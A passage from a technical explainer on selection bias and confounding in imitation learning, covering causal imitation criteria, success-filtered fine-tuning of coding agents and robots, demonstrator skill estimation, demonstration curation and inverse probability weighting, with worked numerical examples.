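An analyst who knows the overall share of risky plays from another source can then recover the whole policy from the clips. If the two situations are equally common, that share is 35%, and Bayes' rule gives both the 50% and 20% rates. This works only if the upload rate depends on the action alone. Bareinboim and Pearl, in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, give an exact condition for recovering the odds ratio and a method that uses instrumental variables to recover other measures.

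A diagram with one selection node also assumes that each case is either entirely present or entirely absent. Karvanen (2014), in *Study design in causal models*, draws a separate node for each stage of selection and for each measurement, and explains that Bareinboim and Pearl's results apply when a single node controls all the measurements. A single node fits an uploaded clip reasonably well, but not Meta's pause button, which removed some stretches of a working day and kept others. To model the pause button, an analyst would need a selection node for each stretch, with an arrow into each from the employee's intentions at the time.

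Randomisation would not have solved these problems, because it happens after people have agreed to take part. In *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic*, He, Wang and Li use the example of a drug trial that enrols 70% of severely ill patients and 30% of mildly ill ones. Assigning treatment at random makes the groups within the trial comparable, but the trial still over-represents severe cases. Likewise, randomly assigning volunteers to two robot controllers would allow a fair comparison between the controllers, but the volunteers would be no more typical than before.

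### Hidden causes in complete recordings

Recordings can also omit a variable that affects both the action and the result. This causes confounding, which can ruin imitation even when every episode is in the data.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give the example of learning to drive from drone footage. The drone records the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front. In a simplified version, one binary variable stands for the positions and speeds and another for the light, and the driver should accelerate exactly when the two are equal. The driver sees both and always earns a reward of 1. The light is equally likely to be on or off whatever the positions and speeds are, so a clone that can't see it accelerates half the time, as the driver does, but makes the right choice only half the time and earns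 0.5 on average.

Their imitation backdoor criterion identifies when this kind of failure can be avoided. It requires a set of variables, all available to the clone, that makes the action and the reward independent in the causal diagram once the arrows leaving the action are deleted. Cloning the action from those variables then achieves the demonstrator's performance. For a single decision, the criterion is necessary and sufficient given only the diagram. It fails in the tail-light example because the light affects both the driver's action and the reward. If drivers reacted to the light but it made no difference to the reward, the clone wouldn't need it.

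When there are several decisions, checking each in turn is not enough. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) gives a two-step example that passes the standard test for sequences, even though the demonstrator earns 1 and no clone can earn more than 0.5. The demonstrator's first action depends on a hidden cause, and the reward depends on a later action fitting with it. The clone's first action doesn't depend on that cause. The paper's criterion therefore checks each action assuming that the clone, not the demonstrator, takes all the later ones. A mistake can also be harmless if a later action makes it irrelevant to the result.

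A missing sensor matters less when the clone can infer the hidden variable from variables it does observe. In another of their examples, a driver reacts to a car horn that the recordings omit, but the views ahead, behind and to the side determine whether the horn sounds. A clone with all three views can match the driver, but without the side view its reward falls to 0.5.

More input data can also make imitation worse. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk through mazes. The demonstrator knew which way the robot was facing, but the clone had only a compass that the wind also disturbed. Methods that used every available sensor learned to follow the compass and almost never reached the goal when the wind changed. Behaviour cloning that followed the diagram and ignored the compass reached 88.9% of the demonstrator's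 success rate in a medium maze, 71.2% in a larger maze and 30.8% in a maze for a simulated humanoid, where successful episodes took more than 1,000 steps and small errors built up.

Their new methods, which also practise in the environment, averaged 90% of the demonstrator's success rate. The methods need a known causal diagram and assume that hidden influences last for a limited time, which keeps the calculation manageable. In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) instead look for an instrumental variable, one that affects the state but is unrelated to the hidden cause. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that an agent with some prior knowledge of the reward can outperform a poor demonstrator, whereas causal behaviour cloning can only match one.

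The backdoor criteria address confounding but not selection. They assume the distribution of everything the demonstrators do, with no selection node for episodes that dropped out. Suppose the drone recorded tail lights, but its operators kept mainly clips of aggressive driving. The confounding would be gone, but the clone would still drive too aggressively. For the method to work on selected recordings, the action would also have to be independent of the selection indicator R given the chosen variables.

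### When hidden conditions change after recording

Selection can change how often a hidden context appears in the recordings. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when that frequency differs between the recordings and deployment. In its setting, each episode has a context, such as a patient's disability and preferences. The demonstrator acts optimally with knowledge of the context, but the recordings omit the context. The deployed agent can observe the context and practise in the environment, but it has no reward signal and no information about how the frequencies have changed.

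In a small example, an agent chooses between two rooms, B and C. Only B gives a reward in context 1, and only C does in context 2. Suppose 70% of the recorded episodes go to B. This could be because context 1 made up 70% of the recordings and the demonstrator went to B in that context, or because context 2 made up 70% and the demonstrator went to B in that one. An agent that picks the wrong explanation goes to the wrong room every time and earns nothing. If the agent knew that the recordings had the same mix of contexts as deployment, it could match the more common context with the more common room, unless both contexts were equally common.

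The general theorem assumes that there are at least as many contexts as actions and that the context does not affect state transitions. Under these assumptions, there are always two expert policies that could have produced the same recordings, even though one is the worst possible policy under the reward that the other maximises. Imitation can therefore fail completely without further information, but the theorem does not show that it will fail on every shifted dataset.

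Imitation remains possible if the context affects the environment but not the reward, provided that the recordings include every context met in deployment. Any fixed policy that reproduces the recorded frequencies of states and actions is then optimal. Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this in a grid of rooms where the recordings omitted the position of the walls. Changing how often each wall layout occurred made little difference, because the agent could see the walls. If the context changes the reward by at most ε from a common baseline, matching the recordings lowers performance by at most 2ε.

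These results cover selection on context, but not selection on actions or outcomes. If patients with tremors refuse to be filmed, the recordings contain too few of them, but carers' behaviour with each kind of patient is unchanged. If carers delete every session in which they spilled a drink, the recorded behaviour changes even among patients with the same disability, and the recordings no longer show the carers' policy for any context.

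In a simulated recommendation system, the team trained an agent on 100 expert episodes and gradually shifted the users' hidden traits. The agent reached the optimal score with no shift but learned a catastrophic policy when the shift fully reversed the pattern of traits. The team cautions that these user distributions are not necessarily realistic. When they gave the agent a reward signal and let it reweight whole recorded episodes to match its own experience, it could learn better from the same kind of data, even under a strong shift.

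## Selecting on purpose for success or skill

Developers often delete demonstrations that went badly, because behaviour cloning copies mistakes as readily as good moves and this is the simplest way to improve the policy. Such filtering is selection bias only if the policy should represent everyone in the recordings, for instance to simulate ordinary drivers. A company that just wants its carts to arrive needs to know how much filtering improves the policy and when it stops helping.

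### What a success filter does to a policy

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyzes the most common filter. Success conditioning means collecting episodes, keeping the successful ones, and training a policy to imitate the actions in them. Language model developers do this when they sample several answers and fine-tune on the correct ones, which they call rejection sampling. Robotics teams do it when they train only on runs that an automatic detector marks as successful.

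Let Y equal 1 if an episode succeeds. Write Q(s, a) for the chance of eventual success after action a in state s, and V(s) for the average of Q over the actions the demonstrators take there. The success-conditioned policy is then

π₊(a|s) = P(a|s, Y=1) = π(a|s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

This is the selection identity with the chance of success in place of the recording probability. An action gains weight if it succeeds more often than average and loses weight otherwise.

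Suppose an agent chooses equally often between an action that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 50% of the time, so V is 70%. In every 100 attempts, the better action produces 45 successes and the worse one produces 25. A policy cloned from those 70 successful episodes picks the better action 64% of the time and succeeds about 76% of the time. In the previous section, a filter on exciting plays lowered the success rate from the same 70% to 54%.

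Russo proves that three quantities are equal in every state:

- the relative advantage, which is the rise in the success rate, as a fraction of V(s), when the agent takes one action from π₊ and then carries on as before;
- the size of the policy change, measured by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence Σₐ π(a|s) × (π₊(a|s)/π(a|s) − 1)²;
- the action-influence, which is the variance of Q(s, a) over the demonstrators' actions divided by V(s)².

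The ratio π₊/π equals Q/V, so the χ² divergence is the average of (Q/V − 1)², which is the action-influence. The relative advantage is Σₐ π₊(a|s) × Q(s, a)/V(s) − 1, which is the average of (Q/V)², minus 1. Since Q/V averages 1, both equal the variance of Q/V. In the example, Q is 20 percentage points above or below 70%, so all three quantities equal (0.2/0.7)², or about 0.082, and 70% × 1.082 gives the 76%.

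A filter therefore does little when the choice of action hardly affects success. In Russo's example, a two-armed bandit (a single choice between two options), one arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with 0.505. Demonstrators who pull each arm equally often succeed half the time. After filtering, the clone pulls the better arm with probability 0.505, and its success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always pulling the better arm would give 0.505, so the filter closes 1% of the gap.

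Repeating the filter helps if developers can collect fresh episodes from the new policy each time. In the 90-and-50 example, each round multiplies the odds of the better action by 1.8, so after five rounds the agent picks it 95% of the time. In the bandit, each round multiplies the odds by only 1.02, so reaching 95% would take about 147 rounds. With a fixed set of human recordings, developers get only the first round, because the people do not change their behaviour in response to the filter.

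Exact success conditioning cannot lower the success rate. In every state, the relative increase in V is at least the action-influence, and it is larger if later choices improve too. At the fork between tower and village in the previous section, keeping only successful episodes would raise the players' success rate from 80% to about 84%, while the filter on exciting plays lowered it to 59%.

The filter also limits how much the probability of a rare action can grow. Since Q cannot exceed 1, no action's probability can grow by a factor of more than 1/V(s). If demonstrators succeed 80% of the time, a move that always works but that only 1% of them make rises to just 1.25%. In Russo's terms, success conditioning finds the largest first-order improvement within a limit on the χ² divergence, which heavily penalises putting weight on actions that were rare in the data. The data determine the size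 of that limit, so developers don't have to tune it.

This lets developers check the effect of a success filter without running any policy. They can train one clone on all the episodes and one on only the successes, then compare the two policies' probabilities at states from the successful episodes. If the probabilities barely differ, the filter has had little effect. Russo leaves open how well the check works with finite data and large networks.

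### Where the guarantee stops

The result is exact only if the clone learns π₊ without error, the demonstrators follow a single policy that depends only on the recorded state, and "success" is what the developers want. Real datasets can violate each of these assumptions.

The first problem with selecting for success is that some episodes succeed by luck. Every episode in the filtered 90-and-50 dataset ended in success, yet the clone fails 24% of the time because it reproduces the choices in those episodes but not the luck. This is harmless here, since the clone still does better than the agent it copied. Luck becomes harmful when the filter keeps only episodes with very high scores. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a simple gambling game in which policies that imitate high-scoring episodes fail even with infinite data.

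Suppose a steady action always scores 60 points, while a gamble scores 100 one time in ten and otherwise 0. People choose each half the time and average 35 points. If developers keep every episode above 50 points, the steady action makes up 91% of the kept episodes, and the clone averages about 55. If they raise the cutoff to 90 points, only winning gambles remain, so the clone gambles every time and averages 10.

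Russo shows that a threshold can still beat a filter that follows the true objective. Keeping each episode with a probability proportional to its score would preserve the objective exactly, and in this example the clone would average about 53, slightly less than with the threshold at 50. The gain from any substitute measure over this proportional filter depends on how much more sharply the measure separates the actions and how well its ranking of them correlates with the true ranking. If the correlation is negative, as it is with a threshold of 90, the filter makes the policy worse. In Russo's simulation with 100 arms, moderately high thresholds did much better than the proportional filter, while very high ones favoured erratic arms and did less well.

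One remedy is to condition on something the agent controls. *You Can't Count on Luck* uses statistics that do not depend on the environment's randomness, such as the expected score, instead of the score an episode happened to get. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) conditions on a learned summary of the future that is designed to leave out whatever the agent cannot influence. Both methods need more modelling than deleting episodes does, which is part of the appeal of filtering.

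The guarantee can fail when the data mixes demonstrators, even if every episode is a success. Suppose half the warehouse drivers swing left around a pillar and then steer back to the right, and the other half do the reverse. By the time they steer back, the camera no longer shows the pillar. Every driver gets through, so the filter removes nothing. The clone steers back the wrong way half the time and hits a shelf, so its success rate is 50%, compared with 100% for the drivers. Russo notes that the state may have to include the whole history when several policies produced the data. Adding a few seconds of earlier video to the state would fix this case, but it would not help if the difference between drivers left no trace in the recording before it affected an action.

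Developers also rarely measure success itself. The 18.8-second limit in the mug-in-box study was a proxy for competence, and the usual proxy for coding agents is whether the final program passes a set of tests. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that bad habits survive this check if the agent corrects them before the end, and that a well-organised attempt that fails on a small final mistake gets the same zero as a chaotic one.

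Finally, a success filter removes most examples of trouble. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 cart trips include a skid on a wet floor, and that 10% of those trips and 90% of the others succeed. The filter keeps 20 trips with a skid and 720 without, so skids appear in under 3% of the training episodes. The floor is still wet after deployment, and the clone still skids on 20% of its trips. Having so few examples of skids lowers the clone's success rate only slightly, because even a perfect copy of the demonstrators would succeed on only 10% of the trips with a skid. But a bad response to a skid can also break the cart or injure someone, which a label for on-time arrival does not record.

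Selecting for skill has the same side effect because experts skid less often. *Physical AI* warns that expert demonstrations may not include the error states that novices run into. A clone is at least as likely as a novice to end up in those states.

### What failed episodes are still worth

How much a success filter helps depends on what else is in the failed episodes. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) tested this with coding agents in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*. Their demonstrator, a language model stronger than the one they trained, had made about 25,000 recorded attempts to fix bugs in software projects and failed in 61% of them. They drew 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts and fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on different combinations of them. They then measured how many of the 500 real software issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark each version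 resolved.

The experiments included a finer filter besides the ordinary one, in which a separate critic model labelled each step of an attempt as good, unnecessary or harmful. During training, the harmful steps stayed in the text the student model reads, but the loss skipped them. The student therefore sees the mistake without learning to make it, and learns the recovery if the demonstrator recovered in the next step.

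| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 7.0% |
| Failures only | 27.7% |
| Failures and successes, unfiltered | 28.5% |
| Successes and failures, harmful steps masked in both | 29.4% |
| Failures only, harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
| Successes only | 30.9% |
| Successes, plus failures with harmful steps masked | 32.2% |

The ordinary success filter gained 2.4 points over training on everything, and the step-by-step method gained 3.7. The 1.3-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. It is modest, because retraining the same model with a different random seed changed the result by 1.1 points on average. Having twice as many episodes does not by itself explain the difference, because training on the same 10,000 episodes without masking did worse than training on the 5,000 successes.

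The largest jump in the table comes from imitating the stronger model at all. Training only on that model's failures took the student from 7.0% to 27.7%. For this student, a capable demonstrator's failed attempts were nearly as useful as its successful ones. According to a JetBrains Research blog post about its paper *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a student picks up its teacher's reasoning and tool use even from attempts that end badly. The team checked 20 failed attempts by hand and found that at most 24% of the steps went in the wrong direction.

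The critic correctly labelled only 59% of 444 hand-labelled steps and caught only 28% of the harmful ones. These errors may explain why masking steps in the successful attempts as well lowered the result from 32.2% to 29.4%, since wrongly masking a step in a successful attempt removes good data. In *SWE-Lego* (2026), by contrast, masking mistakes in high-quality episodes added more than 2 points. It used a narrower rule, masking a step only if the software environment returned an error message and ignoring errors from reproducing a bug or running tests. The two projects also used different data, so the narrower rule is only one possible explanation for the difference.

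A second study of coding agents found no benefit from the basic filter. Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, ran 16 fine-tuning experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model and a pool of 67,074 episodes. The agent had resolved the issue in 48% of the episodes. With 500 training episodes, keeping only resolved ones gave a slightly higher loss on held-out episodes than choosing at random (0.479 against 0.474, p = 0.78). At this scale, collecting more data mattered far more than choosing it, since going from 500 random episodes to 1,000 cut the loss by 12.6%.

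Han also ranked the resolved episodes by a quality score based on efficiency and style. The advantage of training on the top-ranked episodes instead of random ones grew from 0.7% at 500 episodes to 3.6% at 2,000, where it was statistically significant (p = 0.016). But Han measured this advantage on held-out episodes that the same score had put in the top 10%. On randomly chosen test episodes the two models did equally well, with a loss of 0.394 each, and on the lowest-scoring episodes the model trained on curated data did worse (0.427 against 0.419). Curation had made the model better at predicting the kind of episode that was selected. It is unknown whether the curated model would fix more bugs, because models of this size resolve only about 1% of SWE-bench issues, too few to compare.

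Failed robot demonstrations show a similar pattern. In *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata, 2026), a person steered a simulated robot arm to lift a cube, producing 50 successful and 50 failed demonstrations. Simply adding the failures to the training data made no obvious difference, as policies trained on the successes alone lifted the cube in 71.0% of tests and policies trained on all 100 demonstrations did so in 71.6%.

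The researchers then gave the network a way to tell successful demonstrations from failed ones. Each demonstration got its own small set of learned numbers, and the training loss pushed these to produce different attention patterns for successes and failures. In use, the robot finds the successful demonstration whose starting image is most like the current one and applies that demonstration's numbers. With this method, the success rate was 74.2% when the training data excluded failed demonstrations and 77.8% when it included them.

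Which failures were added also mattered. Adding only the ten failures most similar to the successes gave 79.4%, ten from the middle of the ranking gave 78.6%, and the ten least similar gave 71.8%. With standard deviations of 2 to 5 points over five training runs, the first two results are indistinguishable, but both are well above the third. Near misses seem to contain information about what separates success from failure, provided that they are labeled as failures. The experiment used one simulated task, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

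### Choosing people and demonstrations by skill

A success label describes one episode, and a skilled operator can fail through bad luck while a poor one succeeds despite a clumsy grasp. Developers who want skilled behaviour may therefore prefer to judge the demonstrator. To do this, they need to know who recorded each episode, and *Physical AI* advises teams to keep anonymised operator identifiers and levels of training with the data.

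If nobody has rated the operators, an algorithm can try to infer their skill from the demonstrations. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) introduced an early method, ILEED, which learns a policy and each operator's expertise at the same time. It lets expertise vary with the state, so an operator can be good at grasping and poor at placing. ILEED treats a poor operator as a noisy version of a good one, so it can account for random errors but not for an operator who consistently pursues the wrong goal.

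*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) extends the model to demonstrators who pursue the wrong goal. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward that demonstrators appear to be pursuing, then trains a policy to pursue it. The paper's method, IRLEED, assumes that demonstrator i acts as if the reward were r + εᵢ, where r is the true reward and εᵢ is that person's error about it. IRLEED estimates this error along with a precision βᵢ, which measures how consistently the person picks actions that look good to them. More precise demonstrators count for more in the estimate of r.

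They prove that if every demonstrator supplies the same number of episodes and the algorithm treats them all as one expert, the resulting policy earns exactly the demonstrators' average reward. Under their model, a larger share of volunteers who perform poorly therefore lowers the policy's reward, which is why some such adjustment is necessary.

In a simulated lunar landing task with three noisy and biased demonstrators, IRLEED's policy earned 1.34 times the best demonstrator's score, using only the recordings. ILEED reached 0.84 times that score, and a standard method that doesn't estimate skill reached 0.81. The test favoured IRLEED because the simulated demonstrators followed nearly the same formula that it assumes. In the video game Qbert, adding recordings of human players to those of a trained program raised IRLEED's score from 8,049 to 9,336, even though the human recordings differed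 in colour and frame rate. The same addition lowered ILEED's score from 5,926 to 5,511. In a task with a hopping robot, IRLEED did worse with a mixture of good and bad demonstrations than was possible with the good ones alone. Developers who know which demonstrator is the expert may do better using only that person's data.

Expertise estimation cannot detect an error that all the demonstrators share. Adding some amount to the reward r and subtracting it from every personal error εᵢ leaves everyone's predicted behaviour unchanged, so the recordings don't determine how to divide a common habit between the two. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is not the only solution. In practice they penalise large personal errors, which pushes shared habits into r. If only drivers who enjoy shortcuts agreed to carry a camera, the method would probably include a preference for shortcuts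 in r. It can rank the demonstrators against each other, but it has no data on people who stayed out.

Other methods select demonstrations by how much they help the policy, not by who is skilled. *CUPID* estimates how the policy's success rate would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training. Engineers first train a policy and run it several times (25 in the real-robot tests). The method then traces each action in those runs back to the demonstrations that made it more likely. Demonstrations gain credit for actions in successful runs and lose credit for actions in failed ones.

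In one test, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and one third picked it up and repositioned it before tucking it in. The policy learned to always slide the bin. When the researchers changed the weight distribution inside the bin, sliding became unreliable and the policy failed in every trial. After CUPID removed the demonstrations most responsible for the failures, or selected the most helpful ones, the success rate was 84% to 88%. Two methods that scored demonstrations for quality gave the pick-up strategy lower scores because it varied more, and their policies kept sliding the bin.

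In another test, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, and the background colour happened to correlate with one of the two pulling motions in the training data. Curation raised the success rate from 44% to 84% by removing that correlation. Both results come from 25 trials per policy. The gains depend on the task. In simulation, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for lifting a cube, but for placing a square nut, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. In the same simulations, the demonstrations that people had rated highest did not always produce the best policies.

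PICKER, the method in *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, avoids both the extra training and the trial runs. It starts with a pretrained policy and a few trusted demonstrations of the target task. On each of these, the policy's predicted action differs from the demonstrated action in some direction. PICKER then searches a large pool for demonstrations where the policy is in a similar situation and its prediction is off in the same direction, because training on those should correct the same error.

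On three robot tasks, PICKER, the method from the first section, selected skilled demonstrations without using the skill labels. Of its picks, 76% were labelled "Better" and 10% "Worse", compared with 30% and 38% of random picks. Policies trained on PICKER's picks succeeded 58.2% of the time, compared with 40.9% for random picks and 35.3% for the trusted demonstrations alone. Another method, which matches demonstrations by visual similarity, took only 63% of its picks from "Better", but its policies succeeded 57.3% of the time, so past some point a higher share of skilled demonstrations added little.

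More data can also hurt, depending on the policy. In a different benchmark, adding the entire pool to the trusted demonstrations lowered one pretrained policy's success rate from 16.9% to 12.1% and raised another's from 15.1% to 19.6%. PICKER improved both, to 18.0% and 24.1%. Because PICKER looks for data that corrects the policy's errors on the trusted demonstrations, whoever records those few demonstrations sets the standard for the rest. Choosing them carelessly would reintroduce selection bias where few people would look for it.

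### A faithful average or one good way of acting

Survey statisticians want an estimate that matches the population, but this can be the wrong aim for a policy, even if everyone in the population is competent. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of an object that a robot can approach from either side, where averaging the two approaches may produce a bad path between them.

Correcting selection bias can make a policy worse. Suppose half of all drivers pass 30 cm to the left of a post's centre and half pass 30 cm to the right, and a cart hits the post if it comes within 20 cm of the centre. A policy that outputs a single position and trains on squared error learns the average, 0, and hits the post. If the recordings instead contain nine drivers who pass on the left for every one who passes on the right, the average moves to 24 cm left of centre and the cart gets past. Correcting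 this bias perfectly would return the average to 0, which is accurate for the full population of drivers but would send the cart back into the post.

*Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025) identifies this as a central difficulty with remotely operated robots, because operators have different preferences and ordinary cloning often blends them into poor or unstable movements. It uses a policy that proposes several actions and learns to choose among them. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, can also keep the two routes separate. Such a policy could pass the post on each side as often as the population does, so a corrected population estimate makes sense again for this kind of policy. It could still combine the start of one style with the end of another, as with the drivers who lost sight of the pillar.

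Some variation among skilled demonstrators only makes learning harder. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that expert operators work at different speeds, and that removing this variation from the training data substantially improved the policies. This correction does not suit tasks such as table tennis, where speed is part of the skill.

Too little variety is also a problem. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) varied how much the shape of the movements differed between demonstrations and measured how often the resulting policies succeeded. With one common type of policy, success first rose with variety and then fell. Very uniform demonstrations didn't prepare the robot for tests that began from an unfamiliar position, and very varied ones gave it conflicting examples. The better the policy had learned a task, the less variety it took to reduce its success.

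A developer may also need the less common strategies later. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) argues that a policy with several ways of doing a task is a better starting point for search or reinforcement learning, which choose the best of many sampled actions. Such a policy is also safer when a constraint appears only during use, such as an obstacle on the usual side. In the recycling-bin test, CUPID could fix the policy only because a third of the demonstrations had used the less common strategy. Keeping only the dominant strategy for consistency would have removed those demonstrations.

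The standard of success can favour one group's way of working. Suppose 900 office workers use a mouse and 100 use a keyboard with a screen reader, and each records one attempt at a task. Within the time limit, 90% of the mouse users and 45% of the screen-reader users finish. Keeping only those successful episodes leaves 810 from mouse users and 45 from screen-reader users, so the screen-reader users' share falls from 10% to about 5%. This does no harm if the policy will complete the task on its own. But if it will suggest each user's next step, the time limit was the wrong test of success for screen-reader users.

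Developers can select for competent actions and still have situations appear in the data as often as they do in real use. Suppose half of 1,000 episodes involve an easy delivery, with a 90% success rate, and half a hard one, with a 30% success rate. A success filter keeps 450 easy episodes and 150 hard ones, so hard deliveries fall from half of the data to a quarter. Counting each hard episode three times restores the balance. If the recorded state shows whether a delivery is easy or hard, this weighting does not change the mix of actions the filter kept for each kind.

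## Weighting by the inverse of the recording probability

Counting each hard delivery three times to offset the success filter is a simple case of inverse probability weighting. This method weights each recorded episode by the inverse of its chance of entering the data, so an episode with a 10% chance counts ten times.

### From survey totals to a cloning loss

The method comes from survey sampling. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published it in 1952. Suppose a survey has a 1 in 2 chance of including each large shop and a 1 in 50 chance of including each small one. To estimate total sales, a statistician multiplies each sampled large shop's sales by 2 and each sampled small shop's by 50, then adds the results. On average, each small shop in the sample represents itself and 49 others that the survey missed.

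For cloning, an episode's training loss takes the place of a shop's sales. Let eᵢ be the recording probability of episode i, given the background facts Xᵢ that the analyst has about it. With N episodes in the target population, the weighted loss is

L_w(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ (Rᵢ/eᵢ) Σₜ log π(aᵢₜ|sᵢₜ)

Unrecorded episodes have R = 0 and drop out of the sum, so the analyst can calculate it from the recorded ones.

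The average of Rᵢ/eᵢ over whether an episode is recorded is P(R=1|X, τ)/e(X), where τ is everything that happens in the episode. If selection is ignorable, τ doesn't affect the probability of recording once X is known, so the numerator equals e(X) and the ratio is 1. The weighted loss is then unbiased, because each episode adds on average what it would have added to a complete dataset. This also requires positivity, since an episode with e = 0 is never recorded. The policy that minimises the weighted loss can still differ from the population's behaviour in a small dataset, but it approaches that behaviour as the data grow.

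*Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (Thomas, Denault and colleagues, 2026) interprets the weights as changing the target of the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the selected records to the population. The paper deals with statistical models, including one of prostate cancer deaths based on biased registry data, but the same interpretation fits behaviour cloning because its loss is also a log loss.

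In the warehouse, careful drivers had a 10% chance of entering the data and shortcut-takers a 40% chance, so their episodes get weights of 10 and 2.5. The 60 careful episodes count as 600 and the 160 shortcut episodes as 400. A clone trained with these weights takes the shortcut 40% of the time, the same rate as among all 1,000 drivers.

Giving every step of an episode the same weight also corrects the mix of people who reach each state. In the narrow aisle, night drivers have a participation rate of 90% and get a weight of 1.11, while day drivers have a rate of 10% and get a weight of 10. The 180 recorded night drivers, half of whom speed, then count as 200, and the 10 recorded day drivers, who all speed, count as 100, which gives the correct 67%. The analyst needs no door counter here, because 10 of the 20 recorded day drivers entered the aisle and their weights scale that number up to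 100.

In *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022) describe the same requirement for models that predict how an environment responds to actions. In a one-step problem, the weights only have to correct for the choice of action, but over many steps they must also correct for how often the behaviour leads to each state.

### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make the result depend more heavily on a few episodes. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, for which Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, a guide to Meta's software for weighting surveys, give the statistician Leslie Kish's formula:

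n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For the warehouse, Kish's formula gives 1,000² / (60 × 10² + 160 × 2.5²) = 1,000,000 / 7,000, or about 143, so the 220 weighted episodes are roughly as informative as 143 equally weighted ones. The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the quantity of interest, but at the junction they are closely related. The figure of 143 is therefore a rough guide, and a calculation specific to the shortcut rate gives about 182.

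The loss of precision can be far worse. If each careful driver had a 0.5% chance of being recorded, about 3 of the 600 would appear in the data, each with a weight of 200, and the effective sample size would be 8. Recording one fewer careful driver would make the corrected shortcut rate 50%, and recording one more would make it 33%.

Normalising the weights fixes a smaller problem, which is that the estimated shares can fail to add up to 100%. Suppose that, by chance, 66 careful drivers agree instead of 60. Dividing the weighted counts by 1,000 then gives 66% careful and 40% shortcut, a total of 106%. Dividing by the sum of the weights, as in the Hájek estimator, gives 62% and 38%. Normalising matters for a reported average, such as the population's success rate, but it doesn't change which policy minimises the loss, because it multiplies every weight by the same number.

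Trimming caps the largest weights, which reduces the variance but brings back some of the bias. In the warehouse, a cap of 5 makes the careful episodes count as 300, while the shortcut episodes still count as 400. The effective sample size rises to 196, but the clone takes the shortcut 57% of the time. A policy that always takes the most probable action would still cut across the loading bay every time. Analysts often set the cap by a rule of thumb. *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026), for example, estimates price inflation from the products that a retailer tracks and clips weights at their 95th percentile. This limits the variance but doesn't measure how much bias has come back.

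### Adding a prediction for the missing episodes

Doubly robust estimators combine weights with a model that predicts the outcome for everyone, recorded or not. Let Y be 1 if a driver takes the shortcut and m(X) the model's prediction from background facts. The estimate of the shortcut rate is

(1/N) Σᵢ m(Xᵢ) + (1/N) Σᵢ (Rᵢ/eᵢ) (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ))

The first part averages the predictions over all 1,000 drivers. The second part uses the recorded drivers to estimate the error in those predictions and corrects for it.

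The estimate is right if either the predictions or the recording probabilities are right. If the model correctly predicts from the shift roster that day drivers never take the shortcut and night drivers always do, every error is zero and the estimate is 40% whatever the weights. If the model instead predicts 73% for everyone but the weights are correct, the careful episodes add 600 × (−0.73) and the shortcut episodes add 400 × 0.27, which lowers the estimate by 33 points to 40%. If both are wrong, with 73% predicted for everyone and all weights equal, the estimate stays at 73%.

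*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) applies this form to AI research agents, which see only the evidence that their searches select. It proves that the estimate is unbiased when the selection probabilities are known. But an unbiased correction can be too noisy to be worth using in full. The version that was most accurate on the tuning questions shrank the correction so much that removing the probabilities changed the average error by only about 0.0001.

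Using the doubly robust form for cloning would require the prediction model to predict what unrecorded people would have done in every state they would have reached. An engineer with such a model would already have most of the policy. The doubly robust form is therefore more practical for estimating a single number, such as the population's shortcut rate, and checking the clone against it.

### Where recording probabilities come from

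The best source of recording probabilities is a known selection rule. Suppose a logging system uploads every session that ends in a crash and a random 1 in 20 of the others. The weights are then exactly 1 for crash sessions and 20 for the rest, and they work even though selection depends on the outcome. But a known rule isn't enough if it is deterministic. NitroGen's activity filter either always keeps a given chunk of video or always drops it, so the kept chunks have a weight of 1 and no weight can represent the dropped ones.

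When there is no known rule, analysts fit a model, usually a logistic regression, that uses background facts to predict who enters the data. The right formula for the weights depends on what the model compares. Sarig and colleagues compare the recorded sample with a separate list of the whole population, which may also include the recorded people. If p is the fitted probability that an entry comes from the sample, the weight is (1 − p)/p. Suppose the warehouse's analyst compares the 220 recorded drivers with the full roster. Day drivers, who are all careful, have 60 entries in the sample and 600 in the roster, so p is 1/11 and the weight is 10. For night drivers, p is 160/560 and the weight is 2.5. Using 1/p by mistake would give weights of 11 and 3.5 and a shortcut rate of 46%.

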